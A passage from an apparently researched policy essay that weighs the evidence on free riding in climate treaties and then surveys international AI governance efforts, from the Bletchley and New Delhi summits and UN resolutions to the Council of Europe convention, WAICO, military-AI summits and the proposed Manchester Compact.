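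Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, objected that standard models of collective action do not imply that states reciprocate or that they do nothing without a treaty. They concluded that the tests do not show how well such models explain climate politics. The ten-state example supports their objection. Each state there does better by not cutting, whatever the others do, so a state that ignores the others is behaving as the model predicts. Free riding means doing too little, so a state can free-ride and still make some cuts. The large state made of four smaller ones cuts without any treaty, and when states can choose how much to cut, each cuts a little on its own.

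Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) held to their position in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, which replied to what they counted as three concerns. Kennard and Schnakenberg's objection does weaken the evidence against free riding, but it supplies no evidence for it. If free-riding theory fits both reciprocity and its absence, its defenders need to name some other observation that would count against it.

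The two explanations can both be true. In the example, the coal industry loses 5, which is more than the 1 the country gains from its own cut but less than the 10 the whole world gains. A government that counted the world's gain would find it easier to overrule the industry, so domestic opposition may win partly because most of the benefit goes abroad.

### Do larger countries do more?

Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, looked for a prediction of free-riding that other explanations do not share. A self-interested government counts only the climate damage to its own people. If countries differ only in population, one with ten times as many people suffers ten times the damage from each ton emitted, so its government would set a carbon price ten times as high. This holds whatever the exact costs and benefits of cutting emissions.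 If governments instead cared about everyone in the world equally, they would all set the same price.

Suppose that a ton of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide, spread evenly over the world's people. The prices that self-interest would produce can then be compared with the average prices that Schmidt and colleagues report for 2020:

| Country | Population | Self-interested price | Actual price |
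|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 331 million | $8.50 | $0.73 |
| Japan | 126 million | $3.20 | $1.93 |
| Sweden | 10 million | $0.26 | $67.40 |

The order is the reverse of the prediction. The United States charged less than self-interest would justify, while Sweden charged about 260 times what self-interest would justify. The $200 figure is illustrative, but changing it would not change the order.

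Across 195 countries, Schmidt and colleagues found no sign that more populous countries set higher carbon prices. Each extra percentage point of world population went with a carbon price 22 cents lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result was much the same without China and India, within Europe, and among the 40 countries that had a carbon price. It also held after controlling for income, governance, dependence on fossil fuels and expected climate damage.

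This is better evidence against free riding than the absence of reciprocity is, but it has a serious gap. Carbon prices leave out subsidies, efficiency standards and limits on power stations, which the United States has relied on more than Sweden has. With only 40 countries pricing carbon, the test could also miss a modest effect of size, though it would be less likely to miss the proportional effect in the theory.

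Most countries had no carbon price, so the result does not show that governments are generous either. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that lobbying, fear of losing industries and lack of public support may matter more than free riding. They cite Kornek and colleagues' (2020) survey of experts from the UN climate convention and the UN's scientific panel on climate change. The experts saw opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle, and rated free riding as very or extremely important less often than most other obstacles. Some may have been reluctant to describe their own governments as free riders.

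### A test that favours the prisoner's dilemma

Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss (2026), in *The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene*, reached the opposite conclusion. They modelled the world as two blocs, each of which gradually does more of whatever has brought it better results, and used carbon dioxide emissions to measure how much the blocs defect. They then looked for the game that best reproduced global emissions from 1850 to 2022.

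A prisoner's dilemma between two unequal blocs fitted best of the eight versions that Banihashemi and colleagues could compare directly. Its typical error was 0.93 billion tonnes a year, compared with 1.53 billion for the best assurance game. The larger bloc produces 79 percent of emissions and defects mainly because it is tempted to exploit the smaller one, which mainly fears being exploited. A game of chicken fitted about as well, but in two different ways that the method could not distinguish. The researchers concluded that climate change is a free-riding problem and not a failure of coordination.

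This is weak evidence about motives. For more than a century of the period, no government was deciding whether to limit emissions to protect the climate. World population grew more than sixfold between 1850 and 2022, but the model includes neither population nor economic growth, so emissions that rose for those reasons would still look like spreading defection. The two blocs are also inferred from a single series of world totals, which does not show how either responded to the other.

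### Do countries follow one another?

If each extra cut is worth less than the one before, a country should do less when others do more. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, tested this version of the theory by comparing each country's climate policy with what all the others had done the year before. A negative coefficient would mean that countries do less when others do more. All of them were positive:

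| Measure of climate policy | Coverage | Coefficient | After allowing for national trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of laws passed (logarithm) | 199 countries and the EU, 1990–2024 | 0.223 | 0.329 |
| Whether a country passed any law | The same | 0.170 | 0.278 |
| OECD index of environmental policy, 0 to 6 | 40 countries, 1990–2020 | 0.986 | 0.864 |
| OECD index of climate policy, 0 to 10 | 49 countries and the EU, 1990–2023 | 1.01 | 0.839 |

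The estimates in the last column account for each country's own steady upward trend in policy. When the number of laws passed elsewhere doubles, a country's chance of passing at least one the next year rises by about 19 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 34 percent. A one-point rise in other countries' average strictness goes with a rise of 0.86 or 0.84 points in a country's own strictness, depending on the index.

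Melnick presents these results as correlations, not causal effects, because something else may have moved many countries at once. Cheaper solar panels, a major UN conference or a run of hot summers could each produce a wave of climate laws even if governments ignored one another. Controlling for steady national trends does not remove the effect of such shared events.

The design makes this problem hard to avoid, because in any given year all 200 governments face almost the same total of laws passed elsewhere. The 7,000 observations therefore contain little more than 35 separate values of that total, one for each year. The data also include laws on adapting to climate change, for example by building flood defences, which protect the country that builds them rather than supplying a public good.

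Even a true causal effect would refute only the version of the theory in which states do less when others do more. Melnick notes that states can do too little for the common good whether or not they respond this way. In the original ten-state example, free riders do not respond to other countries' cuts at all.

### The American elections of 2016 and 2020

To get better evidence of causation, Melnick treated two American presidential elections as sudden changes in what other countries could expect from US climate policy. If countries offset changes in each other's efforts, they should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump's victory in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden's in 2020.

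Neither happened. After the 2016 election, the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month fell by 2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. After the 2020 election, it rose by 7 percentage points, a large increase given that the average was about 12 percent.

The 2016 result is some evidence against the idea that other states step in when the United States steps back. The 2020 result is harder to interpret. A law usually takes months or years to prepare, so one passed just after an election is unlikely to be a response to it. The estimate also uses data from about four years on either side of the election, a period that includes the pandemic, the recovery spending that followed and a deadline for new national pledges. Melnick reports that the result holds after adjustments meant to account for such events, but these events all happened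 around the same time as the election.

### Learning from other countries

Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from each other whether green policy brings economic benefits. The formal model has two countries, and the second acts after seeing what the first has done. The first country's effort leaves less for the second to do, which encourages free riding. But it also suggests that the first country has good reason to expect economic benefits, which encourages the second to invest.

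Suppose the second country believes a strong green economy is worth 2, and the best total effort is the square of that value, or 4. If the first country contributes 1, the second adds 3. If the first contributes 2 and the second learns nothing from this, the second adds only 2. But if the larger contribution persuades the second country that the true value is 2.5, it wants a total of 6.25 and adds 4.25. In this example, learning outweighs free riding if the second country's estimate rises above about 2.24, because it then adds more than its original 3.

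South Korea may be an example. Its governing party campaigned in 2020 on a programme openly modelled on the European Union's Green Deal, and Korean and European officials then compared their plans.

Melnick also tested whether beliefs are correlated with action. In 31 European and Latin American countries, climate policy was stricter when the public considered climate change more serious. In a separate survey, about 900 climate negotiators and scientists rated how ambitious countries' pledges were. Countries with higher ratings later had slightly stricter policies, but each extra point on the five-point rating scale was associated with a score only 0.02 to 0.03 points higher on the ten-point policy index.

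Neither result separates the effect of learning from other explanations. The public surveys measured beliefs about the danger of climate change, not about whether green policy is profitable, and a free-riding state would also cut emissions more if it thought the danger was greater. The experts may have been good at predicting which governments would act.

### Conditional cooperation in pledges

In *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, Rowan (2025) examined whom countries follow by comparing the targets they updated around the 2021 Glasgow conference with those their partners had set under the Paris Agreement. Countries strengthened their targets more when their closest political partners had started with strong ones. Rowan takes this as evidence that the Paris Agreement encouraged conditional cooperation.

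Unlike Melnick's test, this one rules out a trend that affects every country equally, because different countries have different partners. But political partners often resemble each other. Two friendly democracies with strong green parties might both raise their targets even if neither considered the other's.

The word "closest" in Rowan's finding matters for great-power rivalry because, if governments mainly follow their friends, a pledge by the United States might influence Japan but not China. Rivalry could then weaken climate cooperation by limiting how far an example spreads, even if it gave no government a new reason to free ride. Rowan's result is consistent with this but does not test it.

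*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas* (Houser, Larsen and Greenstone, 2023) calculates how many tons other countries promised to cut for each ton the United States promised. It measures each pledge against forecasts made shortly before it, so governments could not make their pledges look bigger by choosing a convenient baseline.

| Pledges | Tons promised by others for each American ton |
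|---|---|
| First Paris pledges, for 2030 | 3.9 |
| Updated pledges, for 2030 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Pledges including net-zero targets, for 2050 | 7.0 to 10.8 |

They call this the "Climate Reciprocity Ratio" and see it as a sign that American policy can prompt cuts elsewhere. The name is too strong, because the ratio counts every ton that other countries pledged, including those they would have pledged without the United States.

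The ratio would also be high if countries did not influence one another. The United States produced roughly an eighth of the world's emissions when it made its first pledge, so the other countries together produced about seven times as much. If every country had independently promised the same percentage cut, the ratio would have been about 7. A ratio of 3.9 means the others promised a little over half as much as the United States, relative to their emissions. Houser and colleagues point out that the ratio for 2050 is higher partly because the American share of emissions is falling.

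The estimate is also unstable. Rhodium Group's earlier *Calculating the Climate Reciprocity Ratio for the US* put it at 6.1 to 6.8. All these figures concern voluntary promises. Houser and colleagues did not use actual emissions because unexpected changes in technology and growth would have obscured the effect of the negotiations.

The timing of countries' climate targets offers some evidence of reciprocity. By the time the Paris conference opened, a year after the joint announcement by the United States and China, 151 countries had announced targets. But governments had agreed in 2013 to submit targets well before the conference, so many would have announced them anyway.

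### Did the Kyoto Protocol reduce emissions?

The Kyoto Protocol is easier to evaluate than the Paris Agreement because it set binding targets for only some countries, so researchers can compare those countries with the rest. But the countries that accepted targets were richer, and many were already growing more slowly or using less coal. The main studies differ in how they account for this.

Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto targets. They reasoned that joining the court shows a general willingness to accept international commitments but should not itself affect emissions. They estimated that Kyoto targets reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 percent. But the emissions caused by what the country consumed, including imported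 goods, did not fall, which suggests that Kyoto moved some emissions abroad.

In *Did the Kyoto Protocol Fail?* (2016), Nicole Grunewald and Inmaculada Martínez-Zarzoso used data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009 to match countries with emissions targets to similar ones without. They found that emissions were about 7 percent lower in the countries with targets. Nada Maamoun's *The Kyoto Protocol* (2019) reached roughly the same figure by estimating how emissions would have developed without the treaty.

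Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) disagreed, finding very little evidence that Kyoto reduced the emissions of major emitters with targets. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, they compared each of these emitters with a weighted mix of countries without targets whose emissions had followed a similar path before the treaty. If Kyoto worked, the emitter's emissions should later have fallen below those of the mix.

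The three studies that estimate an effect of 7 percent share a weakness, which makes their agreement less convincing. Nearly every rich country accepted a target, with the United States the main exception, so any comparison group consists largely of poorer countries, whose emissions may have followed a different path anyway. The collapse of Soviet industry also cut emissions in Eastern Europe for reasons unrelated to the treaty. A modest effect in the countries with targets seems more likely than none, but the effect on world emissions was probably smaller, and may have been zero if production moved elsewhere.

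Kyoto may have reduced emissions through the EU's carbon market, which European governments created partly to meet their targets under the treaty. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the market had cut carbon dioxide emissions by more than a billion tons between 2008 and 2016, or nearly 4 percent of the EU's emissions. But the estimate does not show whether the EU would have created a carbon market without the treaty.

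### What other treaties changed

The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its members to cut sulphur emissions, which cause acid rain, by 30 percent. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, found that members cut their emissions substantially. But after accounting for the kinds of countries that had joined, they found no detectable effect of the protocol, which suggests that its members would have made the cuts anyway.

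Even the Montreal Protocol's early record is open to this doubt. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) studied cuts in CFCs by 61 countries in the late 1980s. They found that the pattern of cuts fit what they would have expected from countries acting in their own interest without a treaty. But their study covers only the first years, so it cannot show whether countries would have phased out CFCs completely without the later amendments, the fund and the trade restrictions.

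The broadest review is *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and co-authors. They collected 224 studies of treaties in many fields and combined the results of the 82 that met a higher standard. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what they were meant to, while those on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve results in those fields.

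That conclusion agrees with models in which treaties need penalties to work, but it doesn't prove them right. States may accept enforcement mainly when they already expect to comply, so treaties with penalties could do better even if the penalties changed nothing. Trade agreements also differ from climate agreements in a more basic way, because a country can deny its market to a partner that cheats but cannot deny anyone a stable climate.

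The review may also be too pessimistic about the most successful treaties. Statistical evaluations usually compare members with non-members, so a treaty that every state joins, such as the Montreal Protocol, is hard to evaluate. An average across treaties is also a poor guide to any one of them, especially when researchers have studied some treaties many times and others never.

### What other states did when the United States left

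After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the EU, Japan and eventually Russia still ratified it, contrary to the prediction that other countries follow a major defector. But the American decision made each remaining large emitter more important to meeting the treaty's 55 percent emissions threshold for taking effect. Later that year, Japan, Canada and Russia won generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests, which made their targets easier to meet. The American exit may therefore have weakened the treaty's terms without reducing its membership any further, an effect that a test counting only members would miss.

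No other state left the Paris Agreement during the first American withdrawal. Melnick tested the effect of the 2016 election and found no clear change in other countries' lawmaking in either direction. Neither fact is strong evidence that other states were indifferent to what the United States did, because it was formally out of the agreement only briefly and other governments could reasonably expect the next president to rejoin.

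The second withdrawal is a better test because the United States is also leaving the 1992 convention, but the evidence so far is mostly descriptive. Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook for four years*, released during the 2025 climate conference, found that almost none of the 40 governments it follows had strengthened their 2030 targets. This may not be a response to the American exit, since the group's warming projections had already barely moved for four years.

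An OECD index, one of the two that Melnick used, shows a similar pattern. The OECD reported in 2025 that climate action worldwide had grown by only 1 percent in 2024, continuing a slowdown that began in 2021. Most of the slowdown happened under Biden, when the United States rejoined the Paris Agreement and passed its largest ever climate law. A simple comparison of the years before and after January 2025 would therefore make the withdrawal look responsible for a trend that started earlier. The slowdown is also some evidence against the idea that American ambition reliably encourages others, although action might have slowed even more without that ambition.

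The UN Environment Programme takes a more favourable view of the Paris Agreement, which the United States has left. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, it credited the agreement in 2025 with a "pivotal" role in lowering projections of future warming. Projections have fallen since 2015, but solar panels and batteries have also become cheaper, so the treaty may not account for all of the decline.

### Why researchers cannot yet test AI agreements this way

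None of these methods would work well for AI today. Researchers can test climate treaties because they can measure emissions in tons, for nearly every country and over several decades. AI has no equivalent measure of restraint. A government or company might slow a dangerous project, spend more on testing or keep a model secret, and outsiders may not see any of it. Safety institutes and published policies are easy to count, but their numbers could rise while a race continues.

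AI also has very few major players, which would make an agreement's effect hard to measure. Kyoto's effect remains disputed even though researchers could compare dozens of countries with targets to more than a hundred without. If the United States and China both accepted a limit on AI, no similar country would remain outside it for comparison. If only one did, other differences between the two countries could explain the results as easily as the agreement could.

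It would also be hard to tell whether a treaty had slowed AI progress. An agreement might delay development by several months, but so could a shortage of chips or a disappointing line of research. It could be just as hard to tell whether a treaty had prevented a disaster of a kind that has never happened. If none occurred in the ten years after an agreement, the treaty might have worked, or the danger might never have been large.

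Some narrower tests could be possible sooner. If states agreed to report large training runs, inspectors could compare the reports with data on chips and electricity use. If several countries adopted the same rule at different times, researchers could check whether companies changed their safety testing when the rule took effect. These tests could show whether states and companies keep particular promises, but not whether one great power would have held back without the other.

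## The record of multilateral agreements on AI

No one can yet measure statistically whether an AI agreement works, so the main evidence is what governments have been willing to sign. Since 2023 they have mostly promised to study the risks, keep talking and respect each other's right to make their own rules. The only multilateral treaty with binding rules on the use of AI is the Council of Europe's, and China took no part in it.

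### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI summit met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China but not Russia. They recognised that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies at home, support a research network and meet again in 2024. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

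The declaration sets no limit on what anyone may build and provides for no inspections. Its signatories agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and that policies will differ with national circumstances. The Trump administration later favoured texts with similar wording, but it was not the first to introduce such language.

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises from fewer governments. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on safety, innovation and inclusivity. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the signatories were mostly Western. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, such as models that could evade human oversight or help someone make a biological weapon. China attended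 the ministers' meeting but did not sign.

Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, separately promised in Seoul to publish the level of risk each considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. No government had made such a conditional promise to stop. But the companies' promise was voluntary, and each chose its own threshold.

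In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, including France, China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the UK did not. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* reports that both declined because the statement lacked "operational clarity" and did too little to address national security. CSIS reports that the Americans objected to its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". If these accounts are right, the British wanted a firmer text and the Americans wanted a looser one.

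The United States rejoined the signatories at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations signed the summit's declaration, which contained no concrete commitments but listed voluntary initiatives, including one to pool research capabilities. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) names the United States, China, the UK and Russia among the signatories.

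| Summit | Endorsers | United States | China | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Joint study of risks, including catastrophic ones |
| Seoul, 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries | No | Yes | Access, jobs and sustainability |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 86 countries and 2 organisations | Yes | Yes | Access, growth, skills and trusted AI |

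None of these declarations binds its signatories or assigns anyone to monitor them. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) called for replacing symbolic gestures with enforceable commitments, but the later summits produced none.

The number of endorsers tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the emphasis moved from catastrophic harm towards access and growth. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, lists secure and trusted AI as only one of the New Delhi declaration's themes. The hosts had changed too. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* describes how France and the EU used the Paris summit to turn from strict rules towards investment. Fortune (2026) reported that many participants in New Delhi hoped to stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from capturing most of AI's benefits. Inviting more countries would probably have changed the emphasis even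 without American pressure.

The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed alongside China in New Delhi a year later, under the same president, so China's presence does not explain the refusal.

### Resolutions and votes at the United Nations

In the UN General Assembly, the United States and China at first supported each other's proposals. In March 2024 the United States sponsored a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July the United States co-sponsored China's resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. Both resolutions are non-binding and exclude military uses. The United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to China at the time, so rivalry did not prevent agreement on texts that required little of either side.

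In August 2025 the Assembly, again without a vote, created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments had promised both the year before in the Global Digital Compact, a broad statement on technology. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and voted against the appointments. Paraguay cast the only other vote against.

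| General Assembly decision | Date | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | No vote | Sponsor | Co-sponsor |
| Building AI capacity | July 2024 | No vote | Co-sponsor | Sponsor |
| Creating the panel and the Dialogue | August 2025 | No vote | Did not block it | Did not block it |
| Appointing the panel's members | February 2026 | 117 to 2 | Against | In favour |

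The panel presented its first report in July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, nevertheless declined to recommend any policies, because they thought recommending them would politicise the panel's evidence.

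The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first AI forum to seat all 193 UN members alongside companies and researchers, though CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU warned against a race to the bottom.

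The Dialogue's written result was a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and delegates did not negotiate an agreement. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the Dialogue's purpose as exchanging best practices, sharing experience and building common approaches. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that. The panel's mandate runs for three years.

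### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Work on its AI treaty began in 2019, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined the later negotiations. Neither China nor Russia took part. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the UK and the EU signed on the first day.

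A state that ratifies the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people a way to complain if a system violates their rights. These duties apply directly to public authorities, but each state may choose whether to apply them to companies or take other measures with the same aim. The treaty has no provisions to slow the development of more capable systems. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

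Parties to the Council of Europe's convention on AI report to a conference of their own representatives, which can discuss a state's record but cannot penalise the state. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and a signature alone does not bind a state to carry out the convention.

During the negotiations, the press reported that the United States and several allies wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies. The option for companies looks like a compromise with that position. The negotiators did not have to weaken the text to win China's consent. American officials may have feared that strict rules would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, but those American companies also had their own reasons to dislike the rules.

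### Two clubs

China has proposed a new institution instead of another declaration. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan among them. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later. The United States is not a member, but 曹 and 孙 (2026), writing for China's state news agency in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, report that WAICO had 38 founding members by November and that China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

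WAICO has a firmer legal basis than the summits because it rests on a treaty. But the ministry's summary of the agreement lists only aims, such as promoting cooperation and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and mentions neither inspections nor limits on members' AI projects. A Chinese spokesman said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries. At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe, experts speaking anonymously called it more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments, and pointed out that no Western state had joined. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was more favourable, calling it a "natural development" of China's earlier proposals, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

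The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. Its declaration is also non-binding. By June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the EU, and 34 countries had joined the United States in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Tanner and colleagues report worries that the two groups could split AI governance into two camps. However, Kazakhstan belongs to both, and smaller countries that want chips from one power and open models from the other have good reason to join both too.

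Pax Silica and WAICO both offer access to technology but, unlike Nordhaus's climate clubs, neither asks its members for restraint in return.

### Military AI

A separate series of summits covers military uses of AI, and the number of signatories has fallen. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023, and South Korea and Spain hosted the next two.

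| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The Hague text was a general call for responsible use. The Seoul text was more specific and stressed that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. At A Coruña, governments considered 20 principles covering human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. Thirty-five governments accepted them, including Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the UK. None of the three texts is binding.

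The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters at A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits on military AI but did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries went ahead. This is unusually direct evidence for the rivalry explanation, although the Netherlands signed. Other participants gave different reasons for the low turnout. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who had advised on the process, said some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates mentioned strained relations between the United States and its European allies.

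The numbers may have fallen because states trusted each other less or because the later texts contained more demanding commitments. Trust and commitments both changed over the same three years, so the counts alone are not enough to separate their effects.

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its parties include the United States, China and Russia, and decisions require consensus, so any party can block them. In 2023 the parties asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by the convention's review conference in November 2026, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. Even if the group agrees on these elements, the parties would still have to negotiate a treaty, again by consensus.

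The General Assembly can pass resolutions without consensus, so its votes show which states object. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against, and China abstained. In December 2025 the Assembly passed another by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia voted against again and China abstained again. The United States, under a different president, now voted against, as did Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi.

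A majority of states could write a treaty on autonomous weapons without the objectors. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in 1997 after consensus talks had produced only weaker rules. Most states have since joined that treaty, though the United States, China and Russia have not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make them less acceptable, but it would not bind the militaries most able to build them.

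### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

The G20, which includes both powers and most other large economies, has recently produced two very different texts. In September 2025, under South Africa's presidency, the *Chair's Statement* (2025) from the G20's AI task force stressed reducing risks and letting all nations take part in making AI fair, safe and inclusive. A year later, under the American presidency, G20 innovation ministers met in North Carolina and adopted the "Carolina Principles". Under these principles, governments should remove obstacles to research, speed up commercial use and limit new regulation to problems that existing rules cannot handle. The ministers also called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technology.

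Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official said before that meeting that Washington would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) says members agreed to the innovation statement, while China accepted only part of a separate text on finance. China was therefore willing to object to language it disliked but did not block the American text on technology, so national sovereignty over AI seems to suit both governments.

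In November 2026 the UK, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, proposed a more demanding agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve science and medicine and be kept from bad actors.

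Independent checks would go further than any of the summit declarations, but the plan for them does not yet specify who would choose the experts, what access they would have, or what would happen if a developer failed one. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026.

The UK also needs the agreement of the American government, which argued in September against new oversight bodies. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. An agreement among willing countries would avoid an American veto, but it might leave out the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

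The UK is waiting for others to some extent. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. This position is consistent with conditional cooperation, but also with wanting an excuse for delay.

### Rivalry and the other explanations

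The think tank Chatham House argues that competition between the United States and China has brought discussions on global AI governance "to a standstill". The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to accept limits by treaty. China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods.

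Both obstacles might exist without the rivalry. A country that has the leading AI companies may resist foreign rules just to protect those companies' profits, and a secretive government may refuse inspectors from any country. Rivalry makes both positions harder to change, because the profits also fund a strategic lead and the inspectors might be working for an adversary.

The timing of American decisions suggests that domestic politics influenced them. The United States signed at Bletchley and in Seoul under President Biden. Under President Trump it refused to sign in Paris, opposed the appointment of the UN panel and reversed its vote on autonomous weapons, although relations with China were poor under both presidents. American withdrawals from climate agreements follow a similar pattern. But the two presidents may have drawn different conclusions from the same rivalry, since Trump's officials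 argue that regulation would help China win. In *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, Curi (2026) reports that even those officials were divided over AI policy while asking other countries to follow their lead.

Company lobbying has clearly weakened some rules. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50 percent in the four years to 2025, to $175 million a year. France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully pressed for weaker requirements for large general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. European companies had to compete with American ones at least as much as with Chinese ones, so great-power rivalry only partly explains that pressure. In Washington, the effects of lobbying and rivalry are also hard to separate, because a company that wants fewer rules can warn that the rules would help China.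 Lobbying explains much less about the votes on autonomous weapons, where armed forces have their own reasons to avoid restrictions.

Governments may also fail to agree because they judge the danger differently. Chatham House says that international agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of risk. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* argues that the major powers are starting to agree about the most catastrophic risks. It cites risk frameworks in China and the United Arab Emirates, laws in Brazil and South Korea, and debates in the US Congress. If that is right, disagreement about the danger is becoming a weaker excuse for failing to act together, and distrust or self-interest must explain more of that failure. But governments with similar frameworks can still disagree about how likely a disaster is.

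The consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, suggest a difference in priorities rather than in beliefs about risk. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Putting capacity-building first makes sense for a government with no advanced AI industry, which can do little about the safety of models built in California or Hangzhou but can ask for computers and training. These priorities probably explain the content of the New Delhi declaration better than rivalry does.

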